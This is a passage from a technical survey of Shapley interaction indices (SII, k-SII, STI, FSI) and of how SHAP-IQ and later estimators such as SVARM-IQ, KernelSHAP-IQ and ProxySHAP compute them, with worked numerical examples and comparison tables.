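FSI and k-SII coincide here, although their definitions have little in common. If each feature is again present with probability p, the expected joint effect of A and B is 6 + 12p, because it depends on whether C is present. Each index averages this effect over p, with different weights. SII and k-SII weight all values of p equally. FSI uses the weights 6p(1 − p), which are largest near 1/2. STI uses 2(1 − p), which is largest near 0, where few other features are present. The average p is therefore 1/2 for SII, k-SII and FSI, but 1/3 for STI. With only three features, the expected joint effect of a pair is linear in p,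 so its average under each index depends only on the average p.

They differ once there is a fourth feature. Suppose four features produce 12 points when all are present and 0 otherwise. The joint effect of any pair is then 12p², so the spread of the weights matters as well as their average.

| | k-SII | STI | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 6 pairs | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Each of the 4 single features | −3 | 0 | −2.4 |
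| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The three explanations describe the same game and are all efficient. Yet a reader would conclude from the k-SII scores that the four features are harmful but combine well, and from the STI scores that they do nothing alone.

The indices disagree more as the group gets larger. If the 12 points needed ten features, the pairs would total 60 under k-SII, 29.5 under FSI and 12 under STI. The single features would then total −48, −17.5 and 0, so that each index still sums to 12. For a group of u features, the pairs' total under k-SII is u/2 times the effect, which grows without limit, while under FSI it never reaches three times the effect.

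If no group larger than k has a nonzero dividend, all three indices equal the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, in the marginal game, this condition holds for every model that is a sum of functions of at most k features each. In the conditional game, the features must also be independent, because correlations can create dividends for groups of features that the model never combines.

Many trained models have larger dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg computed all the dividends for several classifiers on small datasets. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which were often less accurate than additive models with no interactions. For models like these, the choice of index will affect the explanation.

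### Where STI goes wrong

STI's scores below order k depend only on the model's output close to the baseline. At order 2, a feature's score is its effect when every other feature is absent. We rejected these numbers as attributions in the first section because they left out 18 points. STI assigns those 18 points to the pairs, so that objection no longer applies. But an effect measured with every other feature absent may tell us little about the input we are explaining.

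Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus p for each pair, because some pairs don't get along. The table gives the scores at order 2. The k-SII rows follow from the SII scores in their paper.

| p | Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | k-SII | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | STI | 0 | 0.1 |
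| 0.1 | FSI | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| 0.2 | k-SII | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | STI | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | FSI | 0.95 | −0.191 |

The FSI scores are close to 1 and −p, the numbers used to build the game. With p = 0.1, STI makes the pairs look helpful, because the individuals get 0 and the pairs must share the whole output of 5.5 units. With p = 0.2, the full team produces nothing and every STI score is 0, even though a team of five would produce 3 units. These STI scores depend only on the output of the full team and of very small teams, so they don't reflect what teams of other sizes produce.

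The example does suit FSI because, apart from the special rule for one person, the output is exactly a sum of individual and pair effects, which is the form FSI fits. STI's score of 0 for a person working alone is also correct.

### Where k-SII and FSI go wrong

In the running example, adding C never lowers the output, yet k-SII and FSI give C a score of −2. Their order-2 score for a single feature is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. With three features, the weights are 5/6 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining either of the other features alone, and −1/6 for joining both. C's marginal contributions are 0, 0, 0 and 12, so its score is −12/6 = −2, and it would be even lower if C added more when joining both other features.

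This breaks the link with strong monotonicity, which was one of the best arguments for the Shapley value. The −2 makes sense only alongside the other scores, because it offsets some of the 12 points in the pairs AC and BC. A chart of the individual scores alone would mislead people about C.

Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar objection with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1. They expect individual effects of 1 each, as STI gives. If we instead subtract half of the SII pair scores from the Shapley values, as k-SII does, each feature gets 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (Their paper has 1 − c/3 and a threshold of 3, but these don't follow from its own definition.)

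Averaging can also cancel out an interaction. For example, a majority vote among three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. The joint effect of any pair is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so SII averages these to 0. At order 2, k-SII and FSI then give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, the same values they would give for a model that adds up three separate effects of 1/3. STI gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, which at least shows that no single feature can make the output 1 on its own.

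Could an efficient index other than STI avoid negative weights? In one class of indices, every score is a weighted average of discrete derivatives, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) calls these cardinal-probabilistic indices and traces the axioms for them, including two forms of monotonicity, to earlier work by Fujimoto and colleagues. SII is cardinal-probabilistic but not efficient.

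At order 2, adding efficiency leaves only STI. In the unanimity game on A and B, the pair's joint effect is 1 at every coalition, so any average of it is 1. Efficiency and symmetry then require A and B to score 0 individually. But A's marginal contribution is 1 whenever B is already present, so A's score can be 0 only if coalitions containing B get no weight. The same argument works with any other feature in place of B, so only the empty coalition can have weight. Each single feature therefore gets what it produces alone, and the pairs share the rest of each dividend equally, as in STI. The argument extends to higher orders one size at a time.

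If we want a pair's score to be an average of its joint effects, and all the scores to add up, we have to accept either negative weights or STI's dependence on the baseline.

### What the best fit means

FSI's scores are clearly better for predicting the model's output on other coalitions. We can test this on the four-way effect by adding up the scores inside each coalition and comparing the total with the coalition's worth.

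| Features present | Worth | k-SII | STI | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weighted squared error | | 21 | 39 | 19.8 |

The errors in the last row are weighted by the Shapley kernel. FSI has the smallest error because it is defined to minimise this quantity. The error for k-SII is not much larger. STI is exactly right for one feature but predicts half the full effect when three features are present.

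In the running example, the total squared error is 24 for k-SII and FSI and 48 for STI. It was 420 for the Shapley values, which use single features only, so moving from order 1 to order 2 reduces the error far more here than the choice between indices does.

Kim and Lee call FSI the principled choice when the fidelity of an explanation matters. This is reasonable if fidelity means a good fit to the whole table of v under these weights. People who want to know what happens when one feature is missing from the full input need only one row of the comparison above, and k-SII does better than FSI in that row. Someone interested in how the prediction builds up from a meaningful baseline might prefer STI, since it is exact for the first step. Both preferences are consistent with the axioms the three indices share.

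Tests on text haven't settled the choice of index. Dhamdhere and colleagues used STI on a model that rates film reviews, and found that the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the rating. Tsai and colleagues used FSI on another model of film reviews. The words "never" and "forgot" each lowered the rating on their own, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818. Both results match how English works. But negation is probably close to a pure two-word effect, and the indices agree on such effects. A more useful test would need phrases whose meaning depends on three or more words, and an independent way to decide what the scores should be.

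### Newer indices

Fumagalli and colleagues wrote in *SHAP-IQ* that how to define a unique Shapley interaction index was an open research question. People have continued to propose variations. Gevaert and Saeys point out that STI remains efficient if we replace its equal average over orders with a weighted one, much as asymmetric Shapley values do for single features. In the order A, B, C, for example, the pairs AB, AC and BC get 6, 0 and 12, which still add up to 18.

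*Coopetitive Index* (2025) gives axioms for two further indices that measure how far the members of a group cooperate or compete. The two indices share three axioms, including linearity, and differ in a fourth that specifies how to measure cooperation and competition. Each index is the only one that satisfies its four axioms. The axioms concern the formation of coalitions, so they don't determine how to divide a prediction among sets of features.

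Recent work hasn't converged on one index either. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses k-SII to add interactions to a causal version of the Shapley value, while *TT-FSI* focuses on FSI. The method of Thies and colleagues supports up to ten indices because it works from the dividend form, where only the shares q change between indices.

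## How does SHAP-IQ estimate interactions?

Whichever index we choose, exact scores require the model's output for every coalition. With 14 features, this takes 16,384 evaluations, which is practical for a small model, but 30 features require more than a billion. Earlier methods could estimate the scores from fewer evaluations, but each worked only for particular indices. SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, can estimate scores for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy. It doesn't define a new index, so we still have to choose between SII, STI and the rest.

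### Sampling random orders

For single features, a simple method is to draw random orders of the features and average each feature's marginal contribution over them. Each order gives one marginal contribution per feature and needs only n − 1 new evaluations, because the empty and full coalitions are the same every time. Permutation sampling extends this method to SII and STI, but it is much less efficient for them.

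For SII, we measure the joint effect of features that are next to each other in the order. The order C, A, B gives us the joint effect of C and A with nothing else present, which is 0, and of A and B with C present, which is 18. It gives no measurement for B and C, because A comes between them. With 14 features, one order updates 13 of the 91 pairs, so each pair gets a new measurement in about one order out of seven. Each triple gets one in about one order out of 30.

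We have to average only over orders in which the pair is adjacent. Fumagalli and colleagues' algorithm divides by the correct number of orders, but their printed formula for SII averages over all orders and counts 0 when the pair isn't adjacent, which would give A and B a score of 8 instead of 12.

For STI, each random order of the features updates the estimate for every pair, because we measure a pair's joint effect using the features that come before both members. Each measurement uses four coalitions, so with 14 features, which form 91 pairs, one order takes 4 × 91 = 364 evaluations. For triples, one order takes 2,912. A budget of 16,384 evaluations is enough to compute every score for 14 features exactly, but only enough for five random orders when estimating triples.

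Some of this computation is avoidable. In Fumagalli and colleagues' pseudocode, estimating SII up to order 4 for 14 features uses 352 evaluations per ordering of the features, but only 96 different coalitions. If we stored the outputs, we could process more than three times as many orderings with the same number of evaluations.

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested estimating STI with random orders, but in their own experiments they first picked the features with high individual attributions, then computed the interactions exactly among those. This takes much less computation, but it can miss a feature that has a Shapley value of 0 because its effects cancel, even if it interacts strongly with others.

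### Regression for FSI

FSI is the solution to a regression, so Tsai and colleagues estimate it the way KernelSHAP estimates single-feature scores, with interactions added to the fit. Here too, every evaluation helps estimate every score.

They compared this with permutation sampling on 15-word film reviews and on a bank marketing dataset with 17 features. The table shows how many evaluations each method needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

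| Index | Method | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STI | Random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | Random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| FSI | Regression | 887 | 894 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the three indices have different true scores and a fixed error is easier to reach when scores are small. The regression also used regularisation. Still, the gap is large, particularly on the bank data.

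With regression, we have to estimate all the scores up to the chosen order together, even if we want only a few, and it is hard to prove how accurate the estimates are.

### Using one evaluation for every score

SHAP-IQ also uses every evaluation for every score, but it doesn't need a regression. It relies on a different way of writing the index. In the running example, SII averages the joint effect of A and B with C absent and with C present:

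I(AB) = ½(20 − 10 − 4 + 0) + ½(32 − 10 − 4 + 0) = 12

All eight entries in the table of v appear here, and each appears exactly once. The same is true for any set T, because we can split a coalition S in only one way into members of T and other features. The other features determine which joint effect v(S) belongs to, and the number of members of T determines its sign. If r is the number of features that S and T share, we can therefore write the index as

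I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − r) · m(|T|, |S| − r) · v(S), summed over all coalitions S

where m gives the weights that define the index, as in the previous section. The coefficient of v(S) depends only on the size of T, the size of S and the size of their overlap, so we can calculate all the coefficients before running the model.

This is the central theorem of the SHAP-IQ paper. Permutation sampling has to evaluate several related coalitions to measure one joint effect. With the new formula, we can evaluate any coalition by itself and use its value in all the scores. For example, v(AB) = 20 has a coefficient of 1/6 in the Shapley values of A and B and −1/3 in C's. In the SII scores, its coefficient is 1/2 for the pair AB and −1/2 for AC and BC, so it adds 10 points to the score of AB and subtracts 10 from each of the other pairs.

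#### When the coefficients cancel

Now suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, and we evaluate the coalition of A and B. The table shows the coefficient of v(AB) in the score of each pair.

| Index | AB | AC, AD, BC and BD, each | CD | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| STI | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| FSI | 3/10 | −1/5 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

For SII and STI, the coefficients add up to zero. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for any order k and every coalition with at least k and at most n − k features. Evaluating one of these coalitions therefore changes how the total is divided among the pairs, but not the total itself.

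This keeps STI estimates efficient, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction. At order 2, each single feature's score is what that feature produces alone, which we can compute exactly. We can also compute the pairs' total exactly, because it depends on few enough coalitions to evaluate them all. Random sampling affects only how that total is divided among the pairs.

For k-SII, efficiency depends instead on whether the estimated Shapley values add up to the prediction. At order 2, we subtract half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair, so an error in the pair's score cancels out of the total. In the four-feature example, v(AB) has a coefficient of 1/12 in the Shapley values of A and B and −1/12 in those of C and D, so it cancels out of their sum too.

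The FSI coefficients for pairs don't cancel. Fumagalli and colleagues leave this for future research, but it happens because FSI gives part of the effect of each larger group to single features. The dividend shares from the previous section give v(AB) a coefficient of 2/15 in the order-2 scores of A and B and −1/30 in those of C and D. These add up to 1/5, which offsets the −1/5 from the pairs. FSI estimates would therefore be efficient if we estimated both orders from the same sample.

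SHAP-IQ as published estimates only the highest order of FSI, because Fumagalli and colleagues had no closed formula for the weights at lower orders. The central theorem still applies to those orders, since FSI satisfies the three axioms that SHAP-IQ requires, so the weights exist. For a given number of features, we can calculate them one at a time from the dividend shares.

### The algorithm

SHAP-IQ evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and samples the rest:

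1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions, then all coalitions of one feature and of n − 1 features, and so on towards the middle for as long as the budget allows.
2. Draw coalitions at random from the remaining sizes and evaluate the model on each.
3. For each score, multiply v(S) by its coefficient and divide by the probability of drawing S. Average the results over the sample.
4. Add this average to the part of the sum computed exactly in step 1.

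There are few coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes, and their coefficients tend to be large, so evaluating them all exactly removes a lot of noise with few evaluations. We continue to the next size if we would expect to draw each of its coalitions at least once by sampling with the remaining budget. Otherwise, we stop evaluating exactly and sample from the remaining coalitions.

The experiments used sampling probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. With 14 features and a budget of 1,000, this gives exact values for the 212 coalitions with at most two or at least 12 features, and leaves 788 evaluations for sampling the other sizes. The guarantee for STI at order k requires exact values for every coalition with fewer than k features, so this budget is enough up to order 3. Order 4 needs either a budget of about 2,800 or sampling probabilities that put more weight on small coalitions.

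The report's definition of v subtracts the baseline output, which is important when coalitions are sampled. Adding 1,000 to every output of a model wouldn't change the exact scores, because the coefficients of all the coalitions add up to zero and the extra 1,000 cancels. In a sample of coalitions, it doesn't cancel completely, so without the subtraction it would add a lot of noise. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the estimates would still be right on average, but their variance would grow with the square of the baseline output.

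The extra arithmetic is small. At order 3 with 14 features there are 469 scores, and every evaluation updates a running average for each one. In a timing test on a 16-word review, running the language model took nearly all the time. We can also update only the scores we want, such as the interactions involving one feature.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Dividing by the probability of drawing each coalition makes the estimates unbiased. If we draw one coalition half as often as another, we give it twice the weight, so each contributes the right amount on average. The estimates are also consistent, meaning they approach the true scores as the sample grows.

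With M sampled coalitions, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound on the error:

P(error > ε) ≤ σ² / (M ε²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. We can estimate it from the sample as the algorithm runs, which gives a standard error for every score.

A simple example shows where the noise comes from. Suppose that a model has four features and adds 1 to its output for each one present, so there are no interactions. We compute the SII score of A and B by evaluating every coalition exactly except the six that contain two features, which we sample with equal probability. The exact part of the sum is 0. Each sampled coalition is worth 2, so after multiplying by its coefficient and dividing by 1/6, we get:

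- 4 if we draw AB or CD
- −2 if we draw one of the other four coalitions

The average over all six is 0, the correct value, but no single draw gives 0. The variance is 8. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability after 640 draws, while the normal approximation suggests about 123. Either number is excessive when there are only six coalitions to evaluate, but SHAP-IQ samples with replacement, so it can draw the same coalition many times.

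Permutation sampling has no error on this model because every joint effect it measures is exactly 0. Its noise depends on how much the joint effects vary, while the noise in SHAP-IQ depends on the size of the model's outputs. SHAP-IQ compensates by using each evaluation to estimate every score, but that may not be enough when the outputs are large and the interactions are small.

### Single features and Unbiased KernelSHAP

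At order 1, SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley values, and the central theorem gives a new formula for them:

φᵢ(v) = v(N)/n + n/(n − 1) · Σ k(S) · v(S) · cᵢ(S)

The sum covers every coalition except the empty one and N, and k(S) is the Shapley kernel. The factor cᵢ(S) is 1 − |S|/n if i belongs to S and −|S|/n if it doesn't. The formula gives each feature an equal share of the prediction, then adds a weighted value for each coalition that contains the feature and subtracts one for each coalition that doesn't. In the running example, A's equal share is 32/3 and the sum adds 19/3, for a total of 17.

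Sampling this sum is the same as an earlier method, Unbiased KernelSHAP, which Covert and Lee (2020) introduced in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They pointed out that the original KernelSHAP uses its sample to estimate both how often each pair of features appears together and how the worth of a coalition varies with the features in it. The frequencies depend only on the sampling probabilities, so Unbiased KernelSHAP calculates them exactly and estimates only the part that depends on the model. Covert and Lee showed that its variance falls in proportion to 1/M. Similar results are hard to prove for the original.

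Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ gives the same estimates as Unbiased KernelSHAP if it uses the same sample and evaluates only the empty and full coalitions exactly. They found an explicit inverse for the matrix in Covert and Lee's formula, which reduces the calculation to a weighted sum. Thies and colleagues therefore describe SHAP-IQ as an extension of Unbiased KernelSHAP to interactions.

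This has a drawback for SHAP-IQ. When Covert and Lee compared their unbiased version with the original on four datasets, the unbiased version needed far more samples to reach the same accuracy.

| Dataset | Samples needed by the unbiased version, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Census income | 30 times |
| Bank marketing | 24 times |
| German credit | 1,269 times |
| Breast cancer | 36 times |

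The additive model above helps explain why. A regression fits an additive model perfectly, so KernelSHAP finds the exact Shapley values once it has enough different coalitions. The unbiased version still has noise from the outputs. Evaluating more of the small and large coalitions exactly, as SHAP-IQ does, should narrow the gap between the two but doesn't eliminate this noise. KernelSHAP's bias was negligible in these tests, so Covert and Lee recommended using it over the unbiased version.

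Covert and Lee also proposed evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement. In the formula above, the two contribute to a feature's score through v(S) − v(N∖S), so anything they have in common cancels. This reduced the number of samples the unbiased version needed by a factor of 2 to 41. The cancellation doesn't happen in SII scores for pairs, because a coalition and its complement have the same coefficient. In the additive example, AB and CD both gave 4, so evaluating them together would not reduce the noise.

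They also suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. SHAP-IQ provides a standard error for each interaction, so we can use a similar rule instead of guessing how many evaluations we need.

### The 2023 experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on two trained models and a set of artificial games, with budgets of up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 evaluations.

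| | Language model | Image classifier | Artificial games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT, rating film reviews | ResNet18 | Sums of 50 unanimity games |
| Features | 14 tokens (words or parts of words) | 14 regions | 30 players |
| Cases | 50 reviews | 50 photographs | 50 games |
| Absent features | Masked | Replaced with an average value | Not needed |

They compared SHAP-IQ with permutation sampling for SII and STI, and with the regression method for FSI. For each method, they measured the average squared error of the scores and how many of the ten strongest interactions it identified.

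SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling for both SII and STI. For FSI, the regression method was more accurate on the language model, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on the artificial games. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

For the two trained models, the results at smaller budgets are more relevant to practice, where we would use sampling to save evaluations. Each model has 14 features and therefore 16,384 coalitions, and Fumagalli and colleagues ran both models on all of them to find the true scores. The largest budget is enough to do the same, so we could compute every index exactly and would have no reason to estimate it. SHAP-IQ is also nearly exact at that budget, since its rule evaluates every coalition except perhaps the 3,432 that contain seven features.

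The artificial games are a better test of SHAP-IQ's intended use. With 30 features, a budget of 16,384 evaluations covers only one coalition in 65,536. The true scores can still be computed because the games are sums of unanimity games, so their dividends are known in advance and the scores follow by linearity.

But these games probably suit SHAP-IQ better than a typical model would. Each group is equally likely to have any size up to 30, so many of the effects appear only when many features are present. On average, a coalition of 15 features is worth only about 3% of what all 30 are worth. SHAP-IQ's noise comes from the worths of the sampled coalitions, many of which are close to 0. The regression has to fit scores for single features and pairs to effects that mostly involve much larger groups. When half the words in a review are masked, a language model usually still rates it as somewhat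 positive or negative, so SHAP-IQ's advantage may not carry over.

Fumagalli and colleagues also applied the method to a film review of 23 tokens, which form more than eight million coalitions. The reviewer calls the film gruesome but "not bad", and tells people who like Hannibal that they'll love it. The estimated scores were strongly positive for the pair "not" and "bad" and for the group "'ll", "love" and "this". These scores make sense, although nobody computed the exact ones for comparison.

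### Noise in k-SII

The estimates are least reliable when we combine them. With 14 features, a feature's k-SII score at order 2 combines one estimated Shapley value with 13 estimated interactions, each with its own error. Higher orders combine many more estimates. The cancellation above guarantees that the total is correct, even when the individual scores are far off.

Fumagalli and colleagues saw this when they plotted k-SII scores up to order 4. They divided each interaction equally among its features and stacked the shares for each feature, which amplified the noise further. They got more accurate plots by leaving out the random sample and keeping only the part of the sum that SHAP-IQ computes exactly. This version also did better than permutation sampling.

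The additive example helps explain that result. The exact part already gave the right answer of 0, so sampling could only add noise. But leaving out the sample biases the estimates. Suppose four features produce 12 points whenever A and B are both present, and nothing otherwise. The SII score of A and B should be 12, but the exact part gives 8 because it omits the coalition of A and B alone, which accounts for the other 4 points.

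Sampling corrects this on average, but each draw adds either 24 points, with a probability of 1/6, or nothing. The variance of one draw is 80, so the expected squared error after M draws is 80/M. Without sampling, the squared error is always 4² = 16, so sampling is better only with more than five draws. In a real model we don't know the bias, so we can't calculate how many draws sampling needs to be better. The version without sampling also gives no standard errors, because its only error comes from the coalitions it never evaluates.

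## How far have later estimators gone beyond SHAP-IQ?

SHAP-IQ assumes nothing about the model and averages its raw outputs, so its estimates are noisy when the outputs are large. Later methods reduce this noise by using additional facts, for example that coalitions of the same size tend to have similar worths or that only a few interactions matter.

### Grouping similar coalitions

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, still use every evaluation for every score, but they group coalitions before averaging their worths. To score a set T, they put coalitions in the same group, called a stratum, if they contain the same members of T and the same number of other features. They average the worths within each stratum, then combine these averages using the signs and weights of the index.

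In the previous section's example of four features that each add 1 to the output, SHAP-IQ sampled from the six coalitions of two features, and no single draw gave the correct interaction of 0 for A and B. SVARM-IQ puts these six coalitions in four strata:

- AB
- CD
- AC and AD
- BC and BD

All six are worth 2, so one draw from each stratum gives exactly 0. This takes about 10 draws on average, whereas SHAP-IQ needs about 123 to get within 0.5 of the correct score 95% of the time.

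If C and D had different effects, AC and AD would have different worths and some noise would return. But only differences within a stratum cause noise, so adding a constant to every output doesn't change the noise once each stratum has a sample.

The strata don't depend on the index, so one sample can provide estimates of SII, STI and FSI together. The main drawback is the memory needed to store the strata. With 14 features, there are 4,732 strata for pairs and 34,944 for triples.

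Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 16 features. It estimated SII more accurately than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling did for both a language model and an image classifier. For one photograph divided into 16 patches, 5,000 evaluations gave scores that looked almost identical to the exact ones, which require 65,536. For FSI, however, regression was still more accurate.

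### A regression for SII

At that point, regression worked only for Shapley values and FSI, and Kolpaczki and colleagues considered it unclear whether SII could benefit too. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) then found a regression for SII in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, solving what they describe as a long-standing open problem.

Their method first estimates the Shapley values, then fits the pair scores to the remaining errors. In the earlier game, four features produce 12 points only when all are present. Each has a Shapley value of 3, so adding up these values predicts 3, 6 and 9 points for coalitions of one, two and three features. These coalitions are all worth 0, so the pair scores must lower the predictions.

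In this regression, a pair lowers the prediction by half its score when exactly one of its members is present. If every pair has a score of p, the predictions for coalitions of one, two and three features fall by 1.5p, 2p and 1.5p. The regression gives overwhelming weight to coalitions of one and three features, where the ideal reductions are 3 and 9. Both reductions have to equal 1.5p, so the best compromise is 6, which gives p = 4, the SII score.

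KernelSHAP also uses overwhelming weights, which force an exact match. Here, an exact match is usually impossible because a coalition and its complement always get the same reduction.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this regression gives the correct pair scores whenever there are at least four features. For interactions among three or more features, they have only conjectures, which they checked numerically. Their method for these interactions uses the SII formula for the smallest and largest coalitions and regression for the rest. It estimates each interaction size from the errors left by the previous size, so poor estimates for single features or pairs also affect the scores for triples.

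The experiments on KernelSHAP-IQ used trained models with 8 to 16 features and artificial games with up to 40 players. KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than the three sampling methods at explaining predictions of bike rentals and house prices. On a language model, it was about as good as SVARM-IQ for pairs and better for triples. A simpler version that fits all orders at once worked well with few model evaluations, but its interaction scores don't converge to the correct values.

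### Reading interactions from a tree

If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, we can calculate the interactions exactly, without sampling. TreeSHAP-IQ does this for the game that estimates the effect of absent features from how the training examples divide at each split. Thies and colleagues' exact method for the baseline and marginal games extends an earlier algorithm for SII to other indices.

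When the input and the baseline take different branches at a split, the branch we follow depends on whether the split's feature is present. Each leaf is therefore a small game in which a coalition gets the leaf's value if it contains certain features and lacks certain others.

Suppose a leaf contributes 12 points when A is present and B and C are absent. Its dividends are 12 for A, −12 for AB, −12 for AC and 12 for ABC. The SII score of A and B is therefore −12 + 12/2 = −6.

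A leaf that requires many features to be absent has a huge number of dividends. But dividends for feature sets of the same size have the same sign and weight, so we can count them instead of listing them. The time to score a pair of features therefore grows in proportion to the number of leaves. We can also skip any two features that never appear together on a path from the root to a leaf, because their score is 0.

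### Sparse interactions in long inputs

A long prompt has too many interactions to estimate separately, but most of them may be negligible. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods developed for language models, therefore search for a small number of large terms in the game's Fourier representation. This representation gives each set of features a coefficient. We compute a coalition's value by adding the coefficient of every set that has an even number of members in the coalition and subtracting the rest.

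ProxySPEX can handle thousands of features and needs fewer runs of the model than SPEX. As Thies and colleagues describe it, the method fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on sampled coalitions and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. It keeps the smallest set of coefficients whose squares add up to at least 95% of the total for all coefficients, and can then refine them with another regression.

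Here are the Fourier coefficients of the running example, 10A + 4B + 6AB + 12ABC:

| Set | Coefficient | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| None (the constant) | 10 | 100 |
| A | −8 | 64 |
| B | −5 | 25 |
| A, B | 3 | 9 |
| Each of the four sets containing C | 1.5 or −1.5 | 2.25 |

The first four coefficients account for 198 of the total 207, or 95.7%, so the cut-off would remove every term containing C. C's score would fall from 4 to 0, and the output for the full input would be 26 instead of 32. This happens because the Fourier representation spreads the 12 points added only when all three features are present over eight coefficients of 1.5 or −1.5. A game with few dividends can therefore have many small Fourier coefficients.

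The cut-off is less of a problem if a few coefficients dominate. But in one of Thies and colleagues' tests, a cut-off of 99.9% still removed more than 48% of the coefficients and brought little improvement over lower cut-offs.

### Fitting a substitute model

Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees to a sample of coalitions, but computes the interactions directly from the leaves. This is usually much faster than calculating Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as fast as 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d.

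The trees only approximate the model, so their interactions may be wrong. To correct this, ProxySHAP can subtract the trees' prediction from the model's output for each sampled coalition, use SHAP-IQ to estimate the interactions in these residuals, and add the estimates to the trees' scores. If the trees fit well, the residuals are much smaller than the original outputs, so SHAP-IQ's estimates are less noisy.

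#### When the correction makes things worse

The correction can still add more error than it removes. Because SHAP-IQ gives rare coalitions larger multipliers, it can greatly magnify a small residual.

Suppose there are 30 features, and we sample coalitions so that every size is equally likely. When we estimate the score of a set of features, we multiply the value of the coalition made up of exactly those features by 31 for a single feature, 465 for a pair and 4,495 for a triple. We rarely draw this coalition, but when we do, it can change the estimate a lot.

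Thies and colleagues prove that for interactions of order k ≥ 2, the variance is at most proportional to

r² · nᵏ⁻¹ / m

where r is the largest residual, n is the number of features and m is the number of sampled coalitions. For single features, log n replaces nᵏ⁻¹. The correction is worthwhile only if this variance is smaller than the squared error in the trees' scores. If the residuals mostly cancel out in an interaction score, there is little to correct and the extra step mainly adds noise.

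They recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 100 features, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 evaluations. In their tests, the correction improved pair scores in games with up to 90 features when the budget was large enough. It made triple scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even with the largest budgets.

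The theorem assumes that the residuals don't depend on the sample used to correct them, but ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions both to train the trees and to correct their scores. Splitting the sample in two avoids this dependence, but it gave worse results because each step had less data.

#### How large were the tests?

ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most of Thies and colleagues' comparisons on 54 datasets. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better for pairs when there were about 30 features and a large budget. The number of features varied greatly with the type of model:

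| What they explained | Number of features or players | Source of the correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Up to 1,776 | Calculated from the trees |
| Artificial games | 70 and 90 | Known dividends |
| Graph neural networks | 25 and 35 | A specialised exact method |
| Other models of tables, text and images | Up to 25 | Every coalition |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | About 60 to 72 | None available |

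All the tests with more than 1,000 features used boosted trees, which are especially easy for another set of boosted trees to imitate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible advantage and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on the other models. But those tests had far fewer features, so we don't know how accurate ProxySHAP's scores would be for a language model given 1,000 tokens.

Tree settings also matter. For large games and small budgets, 2,000 trees of depth 3 worked better than the default 100 trees of depth 6. The main comparison also used default settings for ProxySPEX, which normally tunes its trees. This may have put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, although the better settings didn't improve its results in the largest games.

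### Exact FSI from every coalition

Kim and Lee designed TT-FSI for a different problem, calculating exact FSI scores when we already have all the outputs.

FSI corrects each set's dividend for larger groups, using weights that depend only on the sizes of the set and the larger group. TT-FSI can therefore go through the features one at a time, tracking how many so far are in the set and how many are in the larger group. With 20 features and scores up to order 3, these two counts have at most 84 combinations.

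TT-FSI calculated the order-3 scores in about 8 seconds when given the model's outputs for all 1,048,576 coalitions of 20 features. Computing those outputs first would take almost three hours at 10 milliseconds per coalition. Kim and Lee consider the method practical for up to about 25 features.

With 14 features, TT-FSI used 21 megabytes of memory, compared with 4.1 gigabytes for an exact method in the shapiq software package. Much of this difference arises because shapiq version 0.1.1 stored the regression weights in a table with a row and a column for every coalition, even though all the entries off the diagonal were 0.

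Kim and Lee also report that TT-FSI is faster than sampling. With 14 features, it took 41 milliseconds, while SHAP-IQ took 337 milliseconds and SVARM-IQ took 15.5 seconds. With 10,000 samples, the sampling methods had root-mean-square errors of 0.15 to 0.40, or about 8% to 20% of the size of the scores. But these times exclude the model runs, which sampling is meant to reduce. The budget of 10,000 samples was also large, since 14 features have only 16,384 coalitions.

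### Better Shapley values from interactions

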